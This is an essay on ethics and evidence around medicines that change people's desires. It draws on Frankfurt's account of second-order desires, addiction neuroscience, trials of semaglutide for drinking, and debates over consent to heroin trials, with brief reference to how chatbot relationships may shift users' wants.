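# Endorsed and Imposed Preference Change in Addiction Medicine, Drug Treatment and AI

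## What it means to welcome a change in one's own desires

Some medical treatments change what a person wants. Appetite-reducing drugs can reduce a constant desire for food, and drugs for alcohol or opioid addiction can weaken cravings for those substances. Some Parkinson's drugs give certain patients an urge to gamble that they never had before. Doctors and ethicists have had to ask whether the patient agreed to the change, whether the patient is glad of it, and whether it can be reversed. The same questions now come up about AI systems, since people who talk to one every day may also come to want different things.

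### Desires about desires

Much of the philosophical vocabulary comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as have a drink. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire, such as a smoker's wish that cigarettes held no appeal. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans form second-order ones.

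Frankfurt drew a further distinction with the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor wants to feel the desire for the drug to understand the patients better, but does not want to take it. Frankfurt used the word "will" only for a desire that moves a person all the way to action, and he called a preference about which desire should do so a "second-order volition". The doctor wants to have the desire but does not want it to become the doctor's will. Similarly, one patient may ask a clinic to take the craving away, while another may ask only for help in not acting on it. A treatment can stop a patient from acting on a craving even if the craving stays as strong as before.

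Frankfurt's best-known illustration is a set of three addicts. All three have the same physiological condition and all three always give in to it.

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug, he also wants to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug he can say, without talking nonsense, that a force other than his own moved him.
- The wanton addict has the craving and perhaps an aversion to the drug as well, but he has no preference about which should win. He may be very clever at getting hold of the drug. It just never occurs to him to ask whether he wants to be moved by the desires he has.
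- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to restore it.

Suppose a doctor gives an unwilling addict, a willing addict and a wanton a medicine that removes the desire for the drug. The unwilling addict now has the will he wanted. The willing addict has lost something he valued and will try to get it back. The wanton's desires have changed, but he has no opinion about the change. The medicine removed the same first-order desire in all three men, so whether it was a rescue or a loss depends on what each man wanted to want. A person without second-order volitions has no stake in whether his craving or his aversion proves stronger.

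From here on, "endorsement" means a person's approval, on reflection, of having a desire or of a change in their desires. Requiring reflection makes this definition stricter than Frankfurt's account, which allows people to form second-order volitions without serious thought or any moral basis. His looser standard is reasonable in a theory of what makes someone a person, but a patient's offhand "I don't mind" is weak evidence that they welcome what a drug has done to them.

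Real patients are also messier than the three addicts. Frankfurt stipulated that the craving always wins, whereas Edmund Henden, in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* (2013), accepts the evidence that people addicted to heroin can generally resist it, and that money worries, fear of arrest or thoughts about being a parent often stop them from using. Many are ambivalent at the second order too. Frankfurt recognised this, and thought that a severe enough conflict could leave a person with no settled view about which desire should win. (Critics have raised harder problems, above all about where second-order volitions come from.)

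### Wanting and liking

Frankfurt treated "wanting" as a single broad category, but neuroscientists who study addiction distinguish wanting, the pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure it gives. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the two depend on different brain processes.

The idea came from an unexpected result in rats. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, was the source of pleasure. Experimenters could test this in rats because the animals lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine in two reward regions of the rats' brains, and the rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any reward on their own. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the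 rats licked their lips as usual, showing that they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

Robinson and Berridge describe addiction as roughly the reverse. Repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system over-reactive in vulnerable people, and the change can last for years after they stop. Reminders of the drug then trigger surges of wanting, while the pleasure of taking it stays level or declines. For example, a man who drinks every evening may enjoy the first beer less than he did ten years ago, and would say so, yet the sight of the bar on his way home makes him want a drink more than it ever did.

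A person can become addicted to a drug without losing pleasure in it. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. On their theory, a widening gap between wanting and liking marks addiction.

A similar but much milder change can happen without a drug. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some of the chatbots behaved as if they were seeking a relationship with the user. Over the sessions, people found these chatbots less engaging but grew sadder about the conversations ending.

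Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull that cues set off. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts this with ordinary wanting, which has a goal that the person can state. The distinction fits the unwilling addict fairly well, since his pull towards the drug looks like "wanting" and his desire to refrain is ordinary wanting. Both are first-order desires. Neither wanting nor liking amounts to endorsement, and the man in the example might enjoy his beer, feel the pull of it, and wholeheartedly wish to be rid of that pull.

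People can also be wrong about what they want. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. Patients can usually report a craving, which is a strong and often intrusive episode of wanting, but some wanting goes unnoticed.

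### Why "endorsed" and "imposed" are not opposites

A change of desire is imposed if it happens without the person's valid consent, and chosen if it happens with it. Whether the person endorses the change depends on what they think of the result, so they can endorse a change that was imposed or fail to endorse one they chose.

In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that another person deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and that the addict is as delighted with his craving as before. Frankfurt held that both of them may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, much as two people may each be fully responsible for a light going on if they flick separate switches at the same time. In his view, a desire can be a person's own even if someone else caused it.

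In medical ethics, "autonomy" usually means acting freely on a plan one has chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this differs from Frankfurt's idea of having the will one wants to have. A patient can meet both conditions, only one, or neither.

| | The person endorses the change | The person does not endorse the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | A patient takes an appetite drug and is glad to have lost a craving for food | A patient takes a drug by choice and regrets the flatness it brought |
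| Imposed | A patient undergoes treatment by force and later approves of it | A patient takes a medicine for a movement disorder and develops an urge to gamble, with no warning that this could happen |

Patients who are glad of the change are easy to find among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which mimic a gut hormone and reduce appetite. Many describe losing "food noise", which *Food Noise in Obesity* (Ortiz-Martínez, 2026) describes as frequent, persistent or intrusive thoughts about food that may be unwanted. In *Patient experiences with liraglutide for obesity and binge eating disorder*, an interview study of one such drug, one patient spoke of "a sort of food peace" and another of sheer relief.

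Regret is harder to document. *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* quotes a participant who had stopped thinking about meals and no longer looked forward to them. That participant voiced no regret, and many others in the study found it liberating to think less about food. But someone who loved cooking for friends could choose the same drug for good reasons, give valid consent, and still dislike the result because they miss the anticipation.

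The most disputed cases are those in which a patient is treated by force and later approves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a futuristic version, in which a patient refuses an intervention that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they will be glad to have had. Under the usual rules of consent, doctors may not carry out a substantial intervention that a capable adult refuses, even to help that person. Later gratitude may affect how people judge the treatment, but it cannot supply the consent that was missing at the time.

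The gambling patient did agree to take the medicine, but consent covers an act only as it was described. The patient agreed to treatment for a movement disorder, and if nobody mentioned gambling, that agreement did not extend to a new desire. A change can therefore be imposed without force or bad intent. If the doctor had explained the risk properly and the patient had accepted it, the case would move up a row in the table and become a choice the patient regrets.

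Someone may resent a change in their desires in the first month and be thankful for it a year later, or the other way round.

### Consent, capacity and reversibility

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives voluntarily, with capacity and with the relevant information. A person can have a strong desire and still consent voluntarily. For Henden, choosing something because one believes there is no acceptable alternative undermines voluntariness.

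Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular choice. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) found the same four skills in the legal standards for competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that, in medicine, a patient can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another.

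Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a change. In *No going back?*, an article about electrical brain stimulation, Pugh (2019) distinguishes changes that are only temporary from changes whose ending a person can control. A common cold is temporary, but nobody can decide when it ends. Reversing a change of desire also requires the changed person to be willing to go back. The willing addict, for example, would refuse a cure even if it were cheap, safe and easy to get.

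### The order of the questions

Someone who has to judge a particular case can take these ideas in the following order. Each answer affects how to read the next.

1. What changed? Consent and endorsement both need an object, so the judge has to know which desire grew or shrank, and whether wanting moved, or liking, or both.
2. Did the person consent, and under what treatment pressure? Treatment pressure is any means of getting someone to accept treatment, from friendly persuasion to a court order.
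3. Does the person endorse the change? The best evidence comes from asking before, during and after, since a single answer may catch a passing mood.
4. Where did that answer come from? A treatment that alters desires might also alter the standards by which the patient judges them. Frankfurt's manufactured willing addict would tell any interviewer that he was delighted.
5. What can be undone, and by whom? Patients who regret a change need a way back. Where there is doubt about a patient's approval, stopping the treatment for a while may allow the judge to ask again without its influence, provided that the effects wear off and the patient agrees to stop.

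## Recording which desires a medicine has changed

A man who reports drinking half as much after starting a new medicine may want alcohol less. He may instead want it as much as before but feel too sick to finish a glass, or he may be telling his doctor what he thinks the doctor hopes to hear. Researchers have several ways to distinguish these possibilities, but none is fully reliable.

### How researchers measure craving

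| Method | What the person does | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Craving scale | Answers a few questions about cravings over the past week | Poor memory, or a wish to please |
| Drinking calendar | Goes back over recent weeks day by day and reports each day's drinks | Drinking can change for reasons other than desire |
| Laboratory self-administration | Drinks as much as they like of a favourite drink while researchers watch | People may drink differently in a laboratory |
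| Cue reactivity | Sees, holds or smells a drink, then rates the urge for it or has a brain scan | The test covers only a few minutes |
| Food-preference task | Chooses between pictures of foods and rates how pleasant each would be | Fullness and nausea affect the answers |

All three semaglutide trials described below used the Penn Alcohol Craving Scale, which has five questions and a top score of 30. Patients rate how often, how strongly and for how long they craved alcohol in the past week, as well as their average craving overall. They also rate how hard it would have been to resist a drink if they had known there was a bottle in the house. A patient who craved alcohol as much as before but had got better at resisting it would score a little lower, so the score reflects both desire and self-control.

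Trials usually measure drinking itself by the number of heavy drinking days. In the Danish trial below, a heavy drinking day meant at least 60 grams of pure alcohol for a man (most of a bottle of wine) or 48 grams for a woman. A blood test for phosphatidylethanol, which the body forms only when alcohol is present, gives a rough check on what people report.

Appetite researchers often use the Leeds Food Preference Questionnaire, in which people see pairs of food photographs and choose the food they most want to eat at that moment. A computer times each choice, and researchers treat quick choices as a sign of wanting. To measure liking, they ask people how pleasant a mouthful of each food would be.

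Du, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy*, count craving scales and cue tests as measures of wanting, and pleasure ratings as measures of liking. They warn that nausea and early fullness can distort both. A patient who reports that food "tastes different" might mean that the flavour has changed, that eating is less enjoyable, or that food is less tempting.

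### What naltrexone and GLP-1 drugs do to wanting and liking

Naltrexone, an approved treatment for alcohol use disorder, blocks the receptors that opioids act on. Drinking makes the brain release its own opioids, which add to the pleasure of alcohol and help trigger dopamine release. When naltrexone blocks those receptors, a drink tends to feel less rewarding and the urge for another is weaker. The drug therefore probably affects liking as well as wanting.

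The long-acting injection has modest benefits. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which patients given the injection had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than those given placebo.

GLP-1 drugs slow stomach emptying and make people feel full sooner, but they also act on the brain. Du and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers stimulated GLP-1 receptors in part of the brainstem of laboratory animals. The animals then worked less hard for sugar, without becoming sluggish or showing signs of nausea. Several studies of people taking these drugs have found weaker brain responses to tempting food.

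The evidence is mixed for the common explanation that GLP-1 drugs reduce the dopamine released in response to rewards. Nadolsky, Kessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* that some studies have found normal or even increased dopamine responses.

It is harder to tell whether GLP-1 drugs reduce liking. Some patients enjoy food less, and Du and colleagues suspect that this often comes from feeling full or queasy. They suggest that the loss of pleasure may be greatest early in treatment, while the loss of temptation can persist. Nobody has cleanly separated the two effects in humans.

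An Italian pilot study shows the difficulty of recording which desires a medicine has changed. In *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, Camajani, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to 38 adults with obesity on the day of their first dose and three months later. On scales from 0 to 10, average craving fell from 6.9 to 4.6 for savoury food and from 5.2 to 3.3 for sweet food, and difficulty in resisting hunger between meals fell from 5.9 to 3.1.

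The patients also reported a moderate loss of pleasure in food, averaging 3.7 out of 10, so liking may have declined along with wanting. But the researchers asked about lost pleasure only at the end, when more than half the patients had moderate or severe nausea or changes in taste. The study also had no comparison group and used an unvalidated questionnaire. People who have just started a weight-loss drug expect to crave food less, which could have affected their answers.

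The changes may not last either, so a record made at three months may be out of date by the end of the year. Camajani and colleagues cite a study in which semaglutide clearly suppressed appetite after 20 weeks, but the difference from placebo was no longer statistically significant at weeks 40 and 60.

### Three trials of semaglutide for drinking

In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults weekly injections of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. They excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to drink less.

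Researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory before treatment and again after eight weeks. Participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes. They then had two hours to drink as much as they wanted, up to a safety limit. Among the 25 people with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less and reached a lower peak breath alcohol level. The drug had no detectable effect on how long people delayed drinking or on whether they drank at all.

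The results at home were similar. Weekly craving fell more on semaglutide than on placebo, people had fewer drinks on days they drank, and heavy drinking days declined faster. But semaglutide did not change how many days people drank, and its effect on average drinks per day, including days without drinking, was not statistically significant.

People who crave alcohol less may still drink on as many days because they often take the first drink out of habit or because a friend is having one. Craving may matter more when they decide whether to have a third. Hendershot and colleagues also suggest that semaglutide may have made people feel full sooner. That could explain why they drank less in the laboratory, but it less obviously explains a drop in craving across the whole week.

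In Copenhagen, Klausen and colleagues ran the largest of the three trials, recruiting 108 people with both obesity and alcohol use disorder who wanted help with their drinking. For 26 weeks, half received semaglutide, building up to a much higher dose than in the American trial, and half received salt water. Everyone could also have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy.

Participants began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. By the end, this had fallen to about five on semaglutide and nine on placebo. As a share of all days, the falls were 41.1 and 26.4 percentage points. After adjusting for differences at the start, the researchers estimated that semaglutide had reduced the share by 13.7 points more than placebo, or about four days a month. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) reports the semaglutide fall as a 41.1% reduction, which understates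 it, because a fall from 57% of days to 16% is a reduction of more than 70%.

Craving scores fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo. The semaglutide group also gained more alcohol-free days, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. As in the American trial, the evidence that people drank less on each occasion was stronger than the evidence that they drank less often.

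People on placebo reported about eight fewer heavy drinking days a month, but their average blood level of phosphatidylethanol did not change, while it fell in the semaglutide group. Part of the mismatch between the placebo group's reports and blood tests probably comes from how the researchers chose the baseline. Volunteers often cut down after their first phone call with a trial, so the researchers used each person's heaviest 30 days out of the previous 40, whereas the blood test reflects recent drinking. Some participants may also have under-reported their drinking at the end.

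The third trial tested semaglutide as a tablet. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave 50 treatment-seeking adults the tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. The main outcome was a cue test at week six. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026), participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes and then rated their craving. The two groups' craving ratings did not differ significantly.

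Yet craving on the Penn scale, which asks about everyday life, fell more on semaglutide. Heavy drinking days and drinks per drinking day also fell more, though average drinks per calendar day did not fall significantly.

### Why the measures disagree

The cue test in the tablet trial used a single question, and the researchers wondered whether that was enough. Craving also comes in episodes, and a clinic visit may not trigger one, even when the participant is holding a beer. A drug that made cravings rarer but not weaker could therefore lower the weekly score without changing the cue test result.

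An earlier trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, found almost the opposite. According to Singh and Das, brain scans showed weaker reactions to alcohol cues, but drinking did not improve in the group as a whole. The weaker brain response is evidence about wanting, but it does not show that people wanted alcohol less in daily life.

Expectation affects what people report. Someone who believes they are taking the real drug may notice every evening when they don't feel like drinking. In the Copenhagen trial, participants wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones during their injections so that they couldn't see the pen or hear it click, but the drug's effects could still reveal who was taking it. Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group, and five people on placebo left the trial because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere. In the tablet trial,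 people on placebo were significantly more likely to guess their group correctly.

Nausea can also reduce drinking directly. A quarter of the semaglutide group in Copenhagen developed an aversion to some foods, compared with one person on placebo. Klausen and colleagues doubt that nausea explains their results, because it usually passed but the reduction in drinking continued. But they did not measure the severity of the nausea systematically, so they could not check whether the people who felt sickest had cut down most.

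A doctor treating one patient also has no placebo group for comparison. In the Copenhagen trial, craving fell two thirds as much on placebo as on semaglutide. If a patient's craving score drops by nine points, the drug may be responsible for only about three of them, and therapy, regular appointments and the decision to seek help may account for the rest. Taking several kinds of measurement before treatment begins would improve the record, but it would not show how much of the change the drug caused.

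### Losing desires without asking to

The people in the 2025 trial had agreed to take a drug that might affect their drinking, but they were not trying to drink less. Many others start a GLP-1 drug for their weight or diabetes and then find alcohol less appealing.

*Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports on a survey by Lori Uscher-Pines and colleagues, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They questioned 2,009 American adults through the RAND American Life Panel, 368 of whom had taken a GLP-1 drug. Nearly half of those who drank when they started the drug said they had cut back on alcohol within three months. Doctors the team interviewed said their patients generally reported fewer cravings for alcohol.

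An earlier study of 7,491 drinkers in an online weight-loss programme had similar results. Patient Care Online's *Antiobesity Medications May Help Lower Alcohol Use, New Study Suggests* reports that 45.3% drank less after starting medication, 52.4% drank the same and 2.3% drank more. Some of those who drank less may have cut down to save calories.

Tyndall, Gasdaska and colleagues (2026), in *Association of GLP‐1 Receptor Agonist Prescriptions and Alcohol Consumption*, used health records and questionnaires from 15,447 Americans to compare people who already had a GLP-1 prescription with people who received one later. Current users scored about 5% lower on a short drinking questionnaire. They tended to drink less often but not less on each occasion, the reverse of what the 2025 trial found. The two results may not directly conflict, because the people in this study were not all heavy drinkers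 and the researchers could not control who received the drugs.

Drinking figures don't measure how many of these people welcomed the change. Some clearly feel better. Michigan Public's *Dizzy after one drink?* (2024) quotes Tamara Hall, who takes tirzepatide, as saying "I feel amazing", but she had joined a weight-loss programme and may have been talking about her weight as much as her drinking. An interviewer would have to ask separately about the lost taste for alcohol, since someone can be delighted with a drug overall and still miss enjoying a glass of wine with friends.

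Singh and Das recommend that doctors record how much alcohol patients drink before prescribing a GLP-1 drug for obesity or diabetes, and tell them that the drug may lead them to drink less. Without that record, a patient asked six months later whether their drinking has changed will have to rely on memory.

Some patients lose interest in things they valued. Nadolsky and colleagues describe three women who lost a great deal of weight on the maximum dose of tirzepatide. All three also lost some motivation.

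- A 62-year-old lost interest in exercise and her hobbies. Both came back when her doctors lowered the dose. Frustrated that her weight loss had stalled, she raised the dose herself, and her motivation quickly faded again without any further weight loss. She recovered fully on a third of the maximum dose.
- A 36-year-old with a history of depression felt "flat", in a way that seemed different to her from her earlier depression. She compared her life to moving along an assembly line. A lower dose helped, and adding the antidepressant bupropion helped further.
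- A 64-year-old stopped the drug for four weeks because of surgery and restarted on half the dose. Only then, according to her doctors, did she realise how much drive she had lost. In her own account she had noticed something earlier. She would hesitate over questions about depression on medical forms, because she felt flat but not depressed.

Three patients are too few to show how common this is. The clinic had no comparison group and used no standard scale, and the second woman joined after reading online that tirzepatide might cause such symptoms. The first woman's history is the best evidence that the drug was responsible, because her motivation fell and rose more than once as her dose changed.

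A questionnaire about depression did not fit the third woman's experience, and one about craving would have recorded a success. A question about her week might have revealed that she had also stopped preparing her food in advance and was doing the minimum of exercise.

### Gaining desires without asking to

Dopamine agonists are drugs that imitate dopamine. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-producing cells, and for restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that often disturbs sleep. In some patients, the drugs create powerful urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. These patients pursue rewards they had little interest in before, which is roughly the reverse of what happened to the rats that lost their dopamine.

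The best-known evidence comes from the DOMINION study, *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub, Koester and colleagues, 2010), which assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Of these patients, 13.6% had at least one of four problems: compulsive buying (5.7%), gambling (5.0%), binge eating (4.3%) or compulsive sexual behaviour (3.5%). The rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among those not taking one.

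DOMINION counted only people who had a problem at the time, so it missed those who developed one later. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2018), followed French patients for several years. They estimated that about half of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist would develop such a problem within five years, compared with 12% of those who had never taken one.

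Parkinson's disease itself affects the brain's reward system, so it might contribute to the urges. Patients with restless legs are a useful check because they do not have Parkinson's and usually take lower doses. In a 2010 study, Cornelius and colleagues found compulsive behaviours in 17 of 100 such patients.

American prescribing information for these drugs now tells doctors to ask patients or their carers directly about new urges, because patients may not recognise them as abnormal. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a similar warning about aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that partly stimulates dopamine receptors.

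Doctors can also screen patients with the Questionnaire for Impulsive-Compulsive Disorders in Parkinson's Disease. In the version with a rating scale, patients report how much they think about gambling, sex, buying and eating, whether they have urges that feel excessive or distressing, and whether they have trouble controlling these behaviours. They also report whether they lie, hide things or borrow money to continue them.

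Some of these questions concern the desire, while others concern what the patient thinks of it. A man thrilled by his new interest in gambling might truthfully answer that his urges are neither excessive nor distressing. He resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, and a form that relied on distress would miss him. His answers about time, secrecy and money depend less on his opinion of the desire, and his wife may be able to answer those questions even if he can't. A good record needs to show when he began to want to gamble, whatever he later thinks of it.

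### Does losing a desire improve self-control?

Even when a record shows that a craving has weakened, people disagree about whether this improves the patient's self-control or simply removes the need for it.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished a temperate person from one who is merely self-controlled. Suppose two people decline a third glass of wine, one who badly wants it and another who has had enough and feels no temptation. Aristotle thought the second was in the better condition, because a temperate person's appetites agree with their judgement, while a self-controlled person has to fight appetites that don't. Many people would still give more credit to the first, because declining was harder.

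On that view, a drug that weakens an unwanted craving seems to move a patient in the right direction. Some evidence also suggests that people with good self-control spend less time fighting temptation. In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann and colleagues had 205 adults carry beepers for a week and report their desires whenever the beepers went off. Those with higher scores on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict between their desires and their other goals, and resisted their desires less often.

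But Aristotle thought temperance was more than having weak appetites. He thought people acquired it through practice, and that a temperate person wants the right things in the right amounts at the right times. A GLP-1 drug can reduce the desire for a wedding dinner as well as for a packet of biscuits at midnight. It can also suppress appetite in someone who needs to eat more, and Singh and Das warn that it could worsen malnutrition in heavy drinkers. A temperate person who learned they were underweight would start to want more food, but a patient on a high dose might know they should eat and still not want to.

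Defenders of the drugs can accept this and argue that many patients already have good judgement about food or alcohol. The unwilling addict knows what he wants to want. If a drug weakens the craving he keeps giving in to, he can act on that judgement and may build habits. The Copenhagen patients had a chance to build them, since their therapy sessions covered craving and how to prevent relapse. But the trial does not show whether anyone formed lasting habits, because the researchers collected no drinking data after treatment ended.

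A simpler defence is that constant thoughts about food are tiring and it is good to be rid of them, even if the patient deserves no credit for it. The patient on liraglutide who described "a sort of food peace" was reporting something valuable. She might have more attention for her work or her children. Some of the relief may come from escaping other people's disapproval, since stigma pushes people towards these drugs. That is a reason to look into why a patient feels relieved, but freedom from the thoughts would still be worth something.

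The more serious worry is that the drugs also weaken appetites worth having. Aristotle called people who take too little delight in food, drink and sex "insensible", and thought they were so rare that they had no name before. Looking forward to dinner can be part of a good day, and people organise much of their family life and friendship around meals. Someone who no longer cares what is for dinner may lose some of that, even if they are healthier.

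The 36-year-old on tirzepatide shows how a loss of appetite can make self-control worse. She knew that she ought to exercise but could not "get herself to do it". She lacked enough desire to act, though her judgement was intact and no competing temptation stopped her. People need some strong appetites to do what they think best, so a drug that weakened all of them would reduce a patient's ability to carry out their plans as well as their temptations.

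So far the trials give little sign that this happens to most people. In Copenhagen, psychological health improved slightly more on semaglutide than on placebo, although overall quality of life did not. In the 2025 trial, depression scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but the 64-year-old's trouble with medical forms suggests that questions about depression can miss a loss of drive. Smoking is a rough test of whether the drugs weaken every desire, but both trials had few smokers and their results conflict. Semaglutide had no detectable effect on smoking in Copenhagen, while in the 2025 trial smokers on the drug cut down more than those on placebo.

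At least some patients can lose the unwanted desire and keep the ones they value. All three women recovered much of their motivation on lower doses, and none regained the weight during the months their doctors followed them. To make this easier to manage, a doctor could ask before the first injection what the patient looks forward to in an ordinary week, and ask about the same things each time the dose goes up.

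## Checking consent before the change

People usually still have a craving when they accept or refuse treatment for it, so the craving may already have influenced their decision. Doctors and ethicists disagree about when that influence makes the decision invalid.

### The four abilities

Researchers usually test the four abilities that make up decision-making capacity with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tools, structured interviews with questions on each ability. Charland (2020), in *A Puzzling Anomaly*, explains that the version for treatment decisions gives no total score because a patient who does well on three abilities may do badly enough on the fourth to lack capacity. This version also has no fixed pass mark, so a clinician still has to judge whether the patient has capacity.

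The assessment gets difficult when the patient's present desires are part of the problem. *Addiction and autonomy* (Henden, 2023) describes "John", an alcoholic who came out of rehab for the first time at 50 and went back to drinking. Suppose an assessor had offered John more treatment that day and he had refused.

1. Understanding. The assessor explains the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and asks John to repeat them in his own words. He would probably pass. He knew that he would lose his job if he kept drinking, and his doctor had told him that it would probably kill him.
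2. Appreciation. The assessor asks whether John thinks the information applies to him. He did not deny the danger, but it seemed "dim, distant, blurry". He had also heard recovering alcoholics say that they enjoyed being sober, and felt that he was different.
3. Reasoning. The assessor asks John to compare the options and explain his preference. He could give a consistent argument: sober life would be dull and painful, alcohol brought relief, and so he would rather drink.
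4. Expressing a choice. John has to state a decision clearly. He had no trouble with this, and bought a litre of vodka.

Whether John has capacity depends on what appreciation requires. If he only has to believe that the facts apply to him, he may well pass. But the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought appreciation included a sense of what each possible future would feel like, and John could hardly imagine life without alcohol. He later stopped drinking, and after eleven years found sober life much better. That supports the stricter reading, though it doesn't prove that he lacked capacity. People without addictions also mispredict how they will feel after a divorce or a career change, and nobody stops them from choosing.

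Assessments of reasoning are open to similar disputes. In England and Wales, the legal test for capacity includes whether a person can "use or weigh" the relevant information. In *Problems of Control*, Craigie and Davies (2018) discuss the court case of Ms X, who had severe anorexia and alcohol dependence. The judge found that she lacked capacity to make decisions about her anorexia but had capacity to make decisions about drinking, partly because she took the calories in alcohol into account. Craigie and Davies point out that this is odd evidence that she could weigh information, since her fear of gaining weight was the reason she lacked capacity about food.

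Very few researchers have measured capacity in people with addictions. In *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (2016), Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues asked Spanish patients to consider joining an invented trial of a headache drug, then interviewed them about it. They judged that 67% of the patients with a substance use disorder had capacity, compared with 84% of patients with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. The gap was not statistically significant, but with only about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

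Understanding and appreciation were the weakest areas. Schooling may explain some of this, because the patients with addictions had less education, and those with only primary schooling were the most likely to lack capacity. The study shows that a diagnosis of addiction is a poor substitute for an assessment. But it tested decisions about headache pills, which none of the patients were addicted to, so it provides little evidence about how people decide when offered the drug they crave.

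### Consent to free heroin

Some clinics prescribe heroin, under supervision, to people whose addiction has not responded to methadone or buprenorphine, the usual substitutes. To test whether this works, researchers need volunteers who are addicted to heroin. Both sides of the debate agree that nobody should consent while intoxicated or in withdrawal, but they disagree about volunteers who are sober.

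In 2002, Louis Charland argued that when a study offers severely addicted people their drug, researchers should presume them incapable of consenting unless they have evidence otherwise. He reasoned that if addiction consists of compulsive drug-seeking, there is reason from the start to doubt that these people can weigh up the offer freely. He also thought that they often lack the stable values needed to compare risks and benefits.

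By 2020, Charland conceded that his call to suspend the presumption of capacity might have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole". He described it as a practical response to doubts about the capacity of a small group of people with severe, treatment-resistant addictions who also had other mental disorders and desperate living conditions. He added that drug dealers also count on their customers' weakened capacity and profit because the customers keep coming back.

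Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu took the opposite view in *Addiction and autonomy* (2006). They argued that the desire for heroin is a strong, regular appetite, like the desire for food or sex, and that appetites do not normally invalidate consent. In their view, only an irresistible force could make the choice non-autonomous, and the desire for heroin is not irresistible. They also denied that wanting something harmful is a sign of irrational or compulsive thinking.

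Charland's argument from compulsion is weak, because we cannot tell from a definition of addiction whether a particular person was compelled. In one Swiss trial, only about a third of the people offered heroin treatment chose to take it. Charland replies that people who turn down free heroin may go straight out and buy some. Even if they do, they may have weighed up the trial sensibly. Someone might refuse, for example, because the clinic requires too many appointments for the treatment to be worthwhile.

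But Foddy and Savulescu set the bar for incapacity too high. Craigie and Davies show that English judges have often found people with anorexia unable to decide about treatment, while accepting that these patients were making choices. The judges asked how badly the illness distorted the patient's weighing of the options, and did not require an irresistible urge. Charland is right that making a choice is not enough to show capacity. The comparison with hunger also needs more support, since a starving person might agree to terms they would reject after a meal.

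### Beliefs about the alternatives

In *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* (2014), Henden and Bærøe argue that both sides of the debate pay too much attention to whether people can resist heroin. They ask instead what options the volunteers believe they have. They use Henden's definition, which says a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. An alternative is unacceptable if it would leave the person so badly off that nobody could reasonably expect them to bear it.

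A false belief can also make a choice involuntary. Henden gives the example of someone who hands over their money at gunpoint without knowing that the robbery is a prank. They could have kept the money, but handing it over was still not voluntary.

A volunteer for a heroin trial could be in a similar position. She can join the trial, keep buying heroin on the street or stop using it. Suppose she can no longer bear life on the street, and has failed to stop so many times that she thinks she never will. She then enrols because she sees no other way out, even if she could stop with the right help. This can happen even if she is able to resist her craving.

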